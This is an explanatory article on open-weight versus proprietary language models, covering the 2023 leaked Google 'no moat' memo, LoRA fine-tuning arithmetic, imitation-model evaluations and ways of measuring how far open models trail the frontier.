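# Open-source language models, proprietary advantage and responsible release

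## What open models, proprietary models and release decisions are

A large language model is a program that writes text, computer code and other material in reply to a request. Its developer decides how other people can use it. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, keeps its models on computers it controls and sells access to them. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, publish finished models online for anyone to download. Since 2023, people in industry and government have argued over how free downloads affect the companies that sell access, and whether it still makes sense to hold back a model that someone might misuse.

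### Weights, training and tests

A language model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, which it learns in training rather than having engineers write them by hand. The software turns the words of a request into numbers, then multiplies by the weights and adds through a long series of steps to get a probability for each word or piece of a word (a *token*) that could come next. It picks one and repeats the process. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) describes the weights as numerical settings that hold patterns, such as which words commonly appear together, and not as a list of memorised answers.

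Running a model also takes its architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and a program to carry it out. Developers who publish weights usually publish these too, and neither is hard to copy. The weights are the expensive part, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights), of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary consumer hard disk, but running the model takes a rack of specialised chips.

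Most of what a model knows comes from *pre-training*, in which the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and adjusts its weights, a little at a time, so that it predicts the next token better. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills, for example to make it answer questions helpfully or refuse some of them. Training after pre-training can improve a model a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more of this later training. *Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights.

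Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has a model carry out jobs at a computer's command line and checks each with a strict test. Moonshot AI reports scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As is common in this field, the company reporting the scores has a model to sell, which is a reason to look for independent tests. Benchmarks also become outdated. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call every benchmark a product of its era and reject measuring all past models on a single set. Several organisations therefore combine many benchmarks into one index.

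### Access through a service, and access by download

A *proprietary* model, also called closed, is one whose weights the developer keeps private. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. They usually pay by the token or by subscription. The newest models from the three big American laboratories are all proprietary. They include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and three of Google's Gemini 4 models, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among that month's releases.

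Since every request passes through the service, the developer can filter or log requests, ban users or switch the model off. Governments can also order the developer to shut a model down. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) mentions an export-control order from the US Commerce Department that forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. If the weights had been on thousands of private machines, the same order would have stopped Anthropic's own service but left those copies running.

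An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People usually find these models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million public models. Users who download a model can do things with it that they couldn't do as customers of a hosted service.

Privacy is the benefit of open models that businesses mention most. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines, so no outside company sees its data. It also stops depending on the developer's plans. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to switch models or break.

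A downloader can also fine-tune the model on any data. Some proprietary developers let customers fine-tune too, but on the developer's machines and under its rules. According to AI Central, fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, can be done in hours on a single high-end chip. A model the size of K3.1 Pro needs far more equipment. Developers have built more than 170,000 derived models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

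Downloaders can also remove restrictions. Filters and monitoring are separate software on the developer's servers, so a downloader can run the model without them. Refusals come with the file because they are trained into the weights, but more training can weaken or remove them. Downloaders can then share copies, altered or not, with people who can do all the same things. If the developer later deletes the original, those copies remain.

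Hardware limits which open-weight models a user can run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models that run on different equipment and found that a user with one server gives up ten points on a widely used index, and a user with one graphics chip gives up twenty-three. Many users therefore own no special hardware and rent the model from a hosting company. One such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. To the customer, this looks much like a proprietary service, but any company with the chips can offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can go to another.

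A release decision is a choice of what to hand over, to whom and when. One model can be released in several ways. Moonshot AI put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face the next day. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to customers in general, while Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, as TecAdmin reports. In a staged release, developers widen access step by step and watch for harm in between. A developer can expand, restrict or close a service at any point, but cannot take back weights once they are published.

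### Open-weight is not open-source

People in this debate often call any model with downloadable weights "open-source". The term has a stricter meaning in software, which Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s. The movement's founders held that users had a right to run, study, modify and redistribute a program, and so needed its source code. A language model has no source code in quite that sense, because its weights come out of training and an engineer can learn very little by reading them.

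In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It keeps the four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. It then requires three things of the developer:

- the parameters, weights included;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
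- information on the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last of these is a little weaker than it appears in many summaries. If the law forbids sharing some of the training data, such as medical records, the developer can provide a thorough description instead, but must still list all publicly available data and say where to get it.

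OLMo, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, meets this standard. Volunteers tested the draft definition on existing models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists OLMo among those that passed. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. The Initiative does not treat these results as certificates. The best-known downloadable models since then also fall short. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classifies the DeepSeek and Kimi models as open weights and OLMo as open source, and AI Central classifies OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss, as open-weight too. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the data information the definition requires. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly meet the standard, since the company publishes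 much of their training data but not all of it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also fails on its licence, because some companies have to ask permission. The terms permit use, modification and redistribution, but a company that offers the model to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a year has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, Metro Libre reports.

The distinction hardly matters for misuse. Someone who wants a model's help in breaking into computers needs only the weights to run it and perhaps remove its refusals. The training data would add almost nothing, and a licence will not deter someone already planning a crime.

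James Landay of Stanford HAI says that open weights let outsiders run a model, but not see what the developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, often with good results, but they can't repeat the training and improve on it. The supply of new open-weight models therefore depends on a fairly small number of companies continuing to pay for them and give them away.

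### Who publishes open weights

In late 2026 most of the popular open models are Chinese. According to 凤凰网's account of a Hugging Face survey, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek hold a majority of the top places on the site. Zhipu AI (GLM) is another Chinese developer of popular open models. The main European developer is the French company Mistral, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) calls the continent's best answer to the American and Chinese laboratories.

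American developers of open models include Nvidia, Ai2, OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama. *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amazon has now unveiled its first open-weight model. Lambert (2026) discusses that model, Ergo, and a new one from the start-up Thinking Machines in *Podcast #21*.

"Open" and "proprietary" describe a particular model and only loosely the company that made it, since several of these companies release both kinds. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models proprietary. Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026 through its service only. Meta, for years the company most people associated with open weights, released its first proprietary model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

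### Three linked claims

The argument about open models usually runs as a chain:

1. Open models are catching up with proprietary ones.
2. The companies with the best proprietary models are therefore losing their advantage.
3. Restricting the release of a model therefore no longer prevents misuse.

The evidence for the opening claim is usually a *lag*, the time between a proprietary model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A lag of three months is short, but "catching up" ought to mean that the lag is shrinking.

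A leaked 2023 Google memo made the commercial claim famous. In the current version, from Cloutier and colleagues, buyers may come to treat models as a commodity and choose on price if open models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost. An investor told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic.

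Neither inference in the chain is reliable. Even if open models narrow the gap, a proprietary developer may still earn well from customers who want the newest model now, or who want a supplier to handle security and legal compliance. This is consistent with the investor's forecast, because 5% of requests could bring in far more than 5% of revenue if they are the hard ones.

Even if proprietary developers lose their commercial advantage and price competition eliminates their profits, one of them might still be the only holder, for some months, of a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Restricting that model would give defenders those months to repair the flaws. Profits depend largely on everyday work, for which a slightly older model is often good enough, but the worst misuse depends on a few rare skills that may well be among the 5% that open models do not yet handle.

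The last claim can be true even when the others are false. If a two-year-old open-weight model can already write convincing fraudulent emails, restricting a new model does little to prevent that kind of fraud, even if open models have since fallen further behind.

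## The 2023 claim that proprietary developers had no lasting advantage

On 4 May 2023 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and the AI industry, published an internal memo by an unnamed Google researcher under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad said that an anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server and let them republish it, and that they had checked its authenticity, tidied the formatting and removed internal links. The memo gave one employee's opinion, not Google's. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked.

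In business, a moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors for a long time. The researcher thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because people working on openly available models were overtaking both. Google's models were still slightly better, the researcher wrote, but the gap was closing "astonishingly quickly". The memo drew attention immediately. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, a post on his software blog the same day, judged the memo genuine and thought its analysis would be sound even if it were not.

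### The argument

The memo does not number its steps, but the argument has five premises:

1. A capable *base model* is in public hands. (A base model has gone through pre-training but not yet through fine-tuning for conversation.)
2. Changing that model is cheap. An update costs about $100 and takes less than a day.
3. The changes accumulate, because each contributor can build on what others have added.
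4. Fast iteration on small models therefore beats size in the long run, and very large models slow their owners down.
5. Users will not pay for a restricted model when a free one of similar quality has no restrictions.

If all five hold, keeping weights private protects a company for a short time at most. The researcher advised Google to publish the weights of some smaller models and to own the platform that others build on, as it does with Chrome and Android. By this reasoning, Meta gained the most in early 2023, because volunteers were improving a model it had designed and it could put their work straight into its products.

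The researcher also pointed out that employees move constantly between laboratories and take their knowledge with them. This movement makes secrecy harder whether or not the premises hold, though it mostly helps rival companies that can afford to train large models. The memo addresses misuse only in a passing remark that open models had "obviated" responsible release.

The researcher cited image generators as a precedent. OpenAI offered DALL-E only as a service, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion. The researcher recalled that cheap fine-tuning had let outsiders adapt Stable Diffusion, which had gained marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations that DALL-E never had. DALL-E then lost most of its cultural influence. The researcher expected the same factors to matter for text models, but left open whether the outcome would be the same.

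One weakness of the analogy is that people can see at a glance whether a picture is good, and a picture of a dragon doesn't have to be accurate, whereas a written answer can look excellent and be wrong. A small model that has learned to produce output that looks right is therefore more useful to an illustrator than to someone with a legal question.

### Seven weeks of releases

The memo's evidence is a timeline from 24 February to 15 April 2023. The table below gives its dates and costs and sorts the entries by what each one changed.

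| Date in the memo | Event | Cost or time stated | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters | none | more capable |
| 3 March | Someone leaks LLaMA's weights | none | puts LLaMA in public hands |
| 12 March | Artem Andreenko runs LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi | none | cheaper to run |
| 13 March | Stanford releases Alpaca; Eric Wang releases Alpaca-LoRA | hours on one graphics card | cheaper to adapt |
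| 18 March | Georgi Gerganov runs LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization | none | cheaper to run |
| 19 March | A group from several universities releases Vicuna | $300 | cheaper to adapt |
| 25 March | Nomic releases GPT4All | $100 | cheaper to adapt |
| 28 March | Cerebras releases its GPT models | none | more capable than earlier open copies of GPT-3 |
| 28 March | LLaMA-Adapter adds instructions and images to LLaMA | one hour | cheaper to adapt |
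| 3 April | Berkeley releases Koala | $100 | cheaper to adapt |
| 15 April | Open Assistant releases a model and a dataset | none | cheaper to adapt |

LLaMA made the other open-source work behind this claim possible. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) introduced fairly small models trained on an unusually large amount of text, 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, so that they would be cheap to run. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and it ran on a single graphics chip. Meta published the code and offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within a week, the weights were circulating publicly.

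The entries on running costs describe fitting LLaMA onto ordinary machines. LLaMA ran on a Raspberry Pi, a bare computer the size of a credit card, but too slowly to be useful. Quantization helped more. Rounding each weight from the usual 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from about 26 gigabytes to about 6.5, which a laptop can hold. Phones followed. In mid-March, Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* noted a speed of one second per token on an old Pixel 5, and the memo reports five tokens a second on a Pixel 6. Rounding the weights lets more people run a model, but it cannot make the model better than the original.

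Most of the remaining entries are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. The leaked models continued a text instead of answering a question, so the obvious improvement was to teach them to follow instructions. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used 175 human-written examples and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips, Nvidia's data-centre processors, and cost less than $100 more. Wang's variant needed only a gaming graphics card. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the trained variant could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi.

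Vicuna and Koala got their training examples from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 conversations, and renting spare cloud capacity at a discount cut the training cost from around $1,000 to $300. GPT4All mattered to the memo's author mainly because it collected several models in one place.

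*LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) describes a different method, which adds a small set of trainable prompts to the upper layers of a frozen LLaMA. According to the memo, the adapted model had 1.2 million trainable parameters, took an hour to train, and set a record on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions with pictures. This is the timeline's best example of a change that needed little training and also added an ability, although it was shown on only one narrow test.

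ChatGPT learned how to respond to users partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Companies usually keep these rankings private. For the Open Assistant project, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who produced most of *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a public collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings. The memo's author wrote that the dataset made this kind of training cheap, which was true for later users of the data because the volunteers had completed 625,000 tasks without pay.

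Apart from LLaMA, only the Cerebras models were new base models. They ranged from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and The Next Platform, a trade publication on computing hardware, reported that Cerebras released them with training data and a licence that allows commercial use. The memo's author took them as proof that the community no longer depended on LLaMA, but compared them with older imitations of GPT-3. The later Koala and Open Assistant models still used LLaMA.

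### Why adapting a model became cheap

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The training software stores extra numbers for each weight, such as running averages of recent changes, so training needs far more memory than using the finished model. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of this extra memory use. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft and described it in *LoRA* (2021), well before LLaMA existed.

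A language model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it:

**W = W₀ + BA**

Here B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀ and can be added to it. The user sets the rank, *r*, low, often below ten. A low rank limits the correction to a few independent patterns of change, but it leaves far fewer numbers to learn, *r* × (*d* + *k*) with LoRA instead of *d* × *k* for a full correction.

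Many matrices in the smallest LLaMA are 4,096 by 4,096, so each has 16,777,216 entries. With rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers per matrix, or 256 times fewer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same matrix size and rank to illustrate the saving.

At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B. Afterwards, the user can permanently add BA to W₀, which leaves the model as fast as it was, or keep it in a separate file and swap it for another when the task changes.

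The method works because adapting a model to a task seems to need only simple changes. Hu and colleagues found that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the matrices were 12,288 wide. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapted version took up about 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. Storing a hundred of them with the original therefore took 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

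The remaining 350 gigabytes of memory held GPT-3 itself. LoRA makes the change to a model small, but anyone who trains or uses that change still has to hold the whole model. The memo's author noted that people could share LoRA files freely because Meta's licence didn't apply to the files. However, the files are useless without a copy of LLaMA.

With that reservation, the premise that models can be changed cheaply holds. The $100 and $300 figures are accurate for the last step, in which someone adjusts a model that another organisation paid to train, often using answers from a third organisation's model.

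### Whether the changes add up

The memo's author argued that contributors can stack low-rank changes to a model. One person adds instruction-following, the next adds dialogue and another adds reasoning. Each update has low rank, but their sum can have a higher rank, so over time the community could change a model as thoroughly as full retraining would.

The mathematics is correct, because the rank of a sum can be as large as the sum of its parts' ranks. At rank 8, an unrestricted change to a matrix 4,096 wide would take at least 512 updates. This does not guarantee that those updates would produce a better model. If two people each train an update on the original LLaMA, each update is fitted to the original weights alone, and the two may interfere when added together. If they train one after the other, the later update can damage what the model learned from the earlier one.

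Research since then suggests that combining updates is possible but takes work. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats methods for mixing several LoRA modules as a distinct branch of research, and there would be little need for that research if improvements accumulated automatically.

For *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained one version of a language model on conversations and answers from ChatGPT, and another on the same material plus about twice as much data from open collections. They expected the second to be better, but raters slightly preferred the first. The difference may have been due to chance.

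The memo's case against retraining also conflicts with its case for cheap adaptation. The researcher wrote that starting from scratch throws away every improvement people have made on top of the old model. Retraining does make the old LoRA files useless, as Willison also observed, but the datasets and methods that produced them remain. If an improvement costs $100, repeating it on a better base model costs about $100 as well, so less is lost by replacing the base as adaptation gets cheaper.

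### How Vicuna and Koala compared with ChatGPT

The claim that free models were nearly as good as ChatGPT rested on a few quick evaluations. In the smallest, five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also found that Alpaca stated falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania.

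The Vicuna team used another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. The team prepared 80 questions in eight categories, showed GPT-4 two models' answers to each and had it score both out of ten. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, which is the basis for the claim that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS marked that figure with an asterisk and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

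Vicuna averaged 8.0 and ChatGPT 8.7. The ratio of these scores does not measure how much of ChatGPT's work Vicuna could do, since plain LLaMA averaged 6.4 even though it often failed to follow instructions at all. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer strictly better on 55% of the questions.

The memo reproduced LMSYS's chart of these results. As Willison describes it, the chart put LLaMA at 68%, Alpaca at 76%, Vicuna at 92%, Google's Bard at 93% and ChatGPT at 100%, and the memo's author added labels showing that the open models came out two weeks and then one week apart. The detailed scores cover only pairs that include Vicuna. The other percentages match what you get by multiplying each model's score relative to Vicuna by Vicuna's 92%. For example, LLaMA earned 74% of Vicuna's points, and 74% of 92% is 68%. The one-week interval is also doubtful, because LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March, not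 on 19 March as in the memo's timeline. That was 17 days after Alpaca, the same interval as between LLaMA and Alpaca.

Members of the Vicuna team later tested GPT-4's reliability as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They gave it pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order of each pair. Its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time, and when it changed, GPT-4 had usually favoured whichever answer came first. In one example, it chose an answer from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's model, over Vicuna's, then chose Vicuna's after the swap. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when given a reference solution.

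Zheng and colleagues still endorsed the method. After they corrected for such faults, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, though this is reassuring only if the human judgments are correct.

For Koala, around 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw pairs of answers without knowing their source and picked the better one or called a tie. On 180 real user queries, Koala won or tied against ChatGPT in slightly more than half of the comparisons. The memo's heading for this result was that real humans could not tell the two apart, but the workers had only judged which answer was better. The Koala team had also removed all programming questions, because such workers could not reliably check the answers. Geng and colleagues reported that Koala made false statements in a very confident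 tone, and suspected that small models pick up a large model's confidence before its accuracy.

### What imitation copied and what it missed

Later in May 2023, much of the Koala team tested that suspicion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which cites the memo as an example of the belief it examines. If a cheap copy trained on ChatGPT's answers could match ChatGPT, a company that sold access to a model would also be giving customers the means to reproduce it.

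They fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data was a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The team also made a narrow set of 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, as did GPT-4. The team then ran standard benchmarks of knowledge and programming.

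The crowd workers were impressed. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The benchmarks gave a very different picture. Broad imitation brought no improvement on any of them and sometimes did harm, as the scores on Natural Questions show:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitating this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
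| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the imitator with the most training data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for plain LLaMA to 98% for that imitator, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

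Crowd workers without specialist knowledge missed such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs. Both can reward an answer for sounding right, so GPT-4's agreement with human judges does not make the Vicuna result reliable.

Adding more imitation data helped little, while using larger base models improved both benchmark scores and ratings. Gudibande and colleagues inferred that light fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model how to present what it learned in pre-training. The Koala post had suggested that the community might do better to collect good data than to build larger systems. A few weeks later, after more careful tests, many of the same people recommended better base models instead.

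In the narrow experiment, by contrast, the larger LLaMA made up 7 of the 11 points that separated it from ChatGPT after imitating ChatGPT on one kind of question. A business that needs one well-defined task may therefore get most of what it wants from a cheap copy. Gudibande and colleagues thought that companies with a lead in capability could keep their advantage, while those that merely fine-tuned someone else's model on private data were easier to imitate. The memo's warning fits the second group much better than Google or OpenAI.

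The study was limited to models of at most 13 billion parameters, and it used a base model's size as a stand-in for its quality. It also tried only the simplest imitation method, training directly on another model's answers. The team mentioned that reinforcement learning guided by the stronger model, or a more careful choice of questions, might do better. Their evidence is strong against the claims of spring 2023, when developers were copying models in roughly this way, but it does not prove that distillation can never transfer ability.

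### What the base model had cost

Every entry in the timeline except Cerebras-GPT is LLaMA itself, a way to run it, a model built from it or, for GPT4All, a collection that included such a model. The small budgets covered only fine-tuning a model that had already been very expensive to train.

Touvron and colleagues report the computing time for each LLaMA model in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). The version with 13 billion parameters took 135,168. Koala and Vicuna both started from that version. Koala took six hours on eight chips, or 48 GPU-hours, and Vicuna took about a day on eight, or 192 at most. Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours and started from the smallest LLaMA, which had taken 82,432. Meta thus used roughly 700 to 3,400 times as much computing time on each model as the teams that adapted it.

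Alpaca's bill works out to about four dollars per GPU-hour. At that rate, the base model for Vicuna and Koala would have cost more than half a million dollars to train, and the final training runs of all four LLaMA models about $7 million. These figures exclude most of the development work. Meta estimated that developing the family took 2,048 chips about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the final runs accounted for 777.

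The timeline supports the premise that the public had a capable base model, if "capable" means about as good as the best of the previous generation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 46.9 and GPT-3 scored 43.9. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4, but an OpenAI model had already scored 77.4. Volunteers had not produced the base model and could not have produced its successor for a few hundred dollars, so they were in effect waiting for another company to pay for one.

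LLaMA's own results are also evidence against the premise that fast work on small models beats size. The four versions came from the same team at the same time, and their MMLU scores rose with size, from 35.1 to 46.9, 57.8 and 63.4. A brief round of instruction fine-tuning raised the largest version's score by 5.5 points, to 68.9. The gain from 13 to 65 billion parameters was three times as large, at 16.5 points.

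Large companies can also use cheap fine-tuning on large models. Hu and colleagues demonstrated LoRA on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the memo's author complained that Google was making too little use of it. A company that fine-tunes its large model this way can keep its lead. Size would become a handicap only if large models took so long to change that small ones could overtake them in the meantime, and the timeline has no example of that. LLaMA's win over GPT-3 is not an example, because it came from a new and costly round of pre-training by a large company, against a model nearly three years old.

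The premise about paying customers holds only if the free model is of similar quality, and in 2023 it was not for any task where facts, programming or mathematics mattered. There were also legal obstacles. Meta's licence barred commercial use of LLaMA, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to build competing models, so the Stanford team allowed Alpaca to be used only for academic research. The memo's author recognised this and replied that individuals can ignore licences more easily than corporations can, which is true, but corporations are the customers who pay most.

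Running a model also costs money, even when its weights are free. Stanford soon took down its public Alpaca demo, partly because of hosting costs and partly because its content filters were inadequate.

### Which predictions came true

The memo was right that developers could adapt models cheaply. *DAgent* (2025), a paper on generating reports from databases, describes LoRA as one of the most widely recognised ways to adapt a model, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are publicly available. The many models derived from Alibaba's Qwen form the sort of ecosystem the Google researcher had in mind.

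The memo was also right that strong free models would arrive. In 2023 the best of them were comparable to ChatGPT only on a lenient test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is now only about three months behind the best proprietary models on Raschka's measure.

However, strong free models did not develop as the researcher expected. The memo described a future of models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which many people would improve in small steps. K3.1 Pro has about 140 times that number. Small models have improved enormously, but Mozilla's comparison by hardware showed that they have not overtaken large models from the same period.

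Large-scale training also did not become a burden that the companies that did it regretted. Moonshot AI followed the memo's advice to reuse weights where possible when it built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, but it was a well-funded company working from an enormous base model. No accumulation of $100 updates to LLaMA produced anything similar.

Meta, described in the memo as the "one clear winner", has since lost its lead in open models to Chinese developers and now releases proprietary models too. Google followed part of the advice, publishing the weights of smaller models but not of its strongest, and OpenAI has done the same. The researcher predicted that open alternatives would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance. The prediction had no date, so it cannot be called false, but three and a half years later the best open-weight model was still behind.

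## How far open models trail proprietary ones

People measure how far open models trail proprietary ones either as a lag in months or as a *score gap*, the difference in points between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model on the same day. Each test has its own scale, so you can't compare a gap of 8 points on one index with a gap of 3 on another. Months seem easier to compare, but estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, and some of the widest disagreements are about a single model.

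### One entry in a tracker

Raschka's tracker covers open-weight models released since May 2024. He takes his scores from version 1 of the Progress Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. He uses that version throughout because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its contents between versions, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, he notes the day a developer published a model's weights, then searches backwards for a publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score. The lag at release is the number of days between the two.

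Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on this index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights. By 3 December 2026, 29 days after the weights were published, the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had beaten Kimi. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, which scores 368, so the score gap on that day was 31 points.

The lag grows by one day every day until a new record-setting open model shortens it at once, so a graph of the lag has a sawtooth shape. Each low point falls on a release day, so a larger figure for the same model a month later is not evidence that its developer has slowed down.

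The lag also depends on whether it is measured to a model's first availability or to the release of its weights. Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro on its own service twelve days before it published the weights, so a customer who didn't need the weights waited 52 days, not 64. The choice of index matters too. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, above Fable 5.1 at 53 and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On the other scale from the company behind that index, K3.1 Pro has not passed Fable 5.1.

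### Looking back and looking ahead

The 93 days are a *backward-looking lag*, which measures how long ago the frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. A *forward-looking lag* is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier, in this case a score of 368. On 3 December that could only be forecast, and the forecast depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and future growth, as scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Headlines that put open models some months "behind" nearly always refer to the backward-looking lag, because anyone can calculate it from past releases.

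The two are equal only if both groups of models improve at the same speed. Suppose the frontier is 8 points ahead and rises by 2 points a month, while the best open model gains 1 point a month. The frontier stood at the open model's level four months ago, but the open model needs eight months to reach today's frontier. At steady rates:

**backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ monthly gain of the frontier**

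**forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ monthly gain of open models**

If open models improve faster than the frontier, the forward-looking lag is the shorter one.

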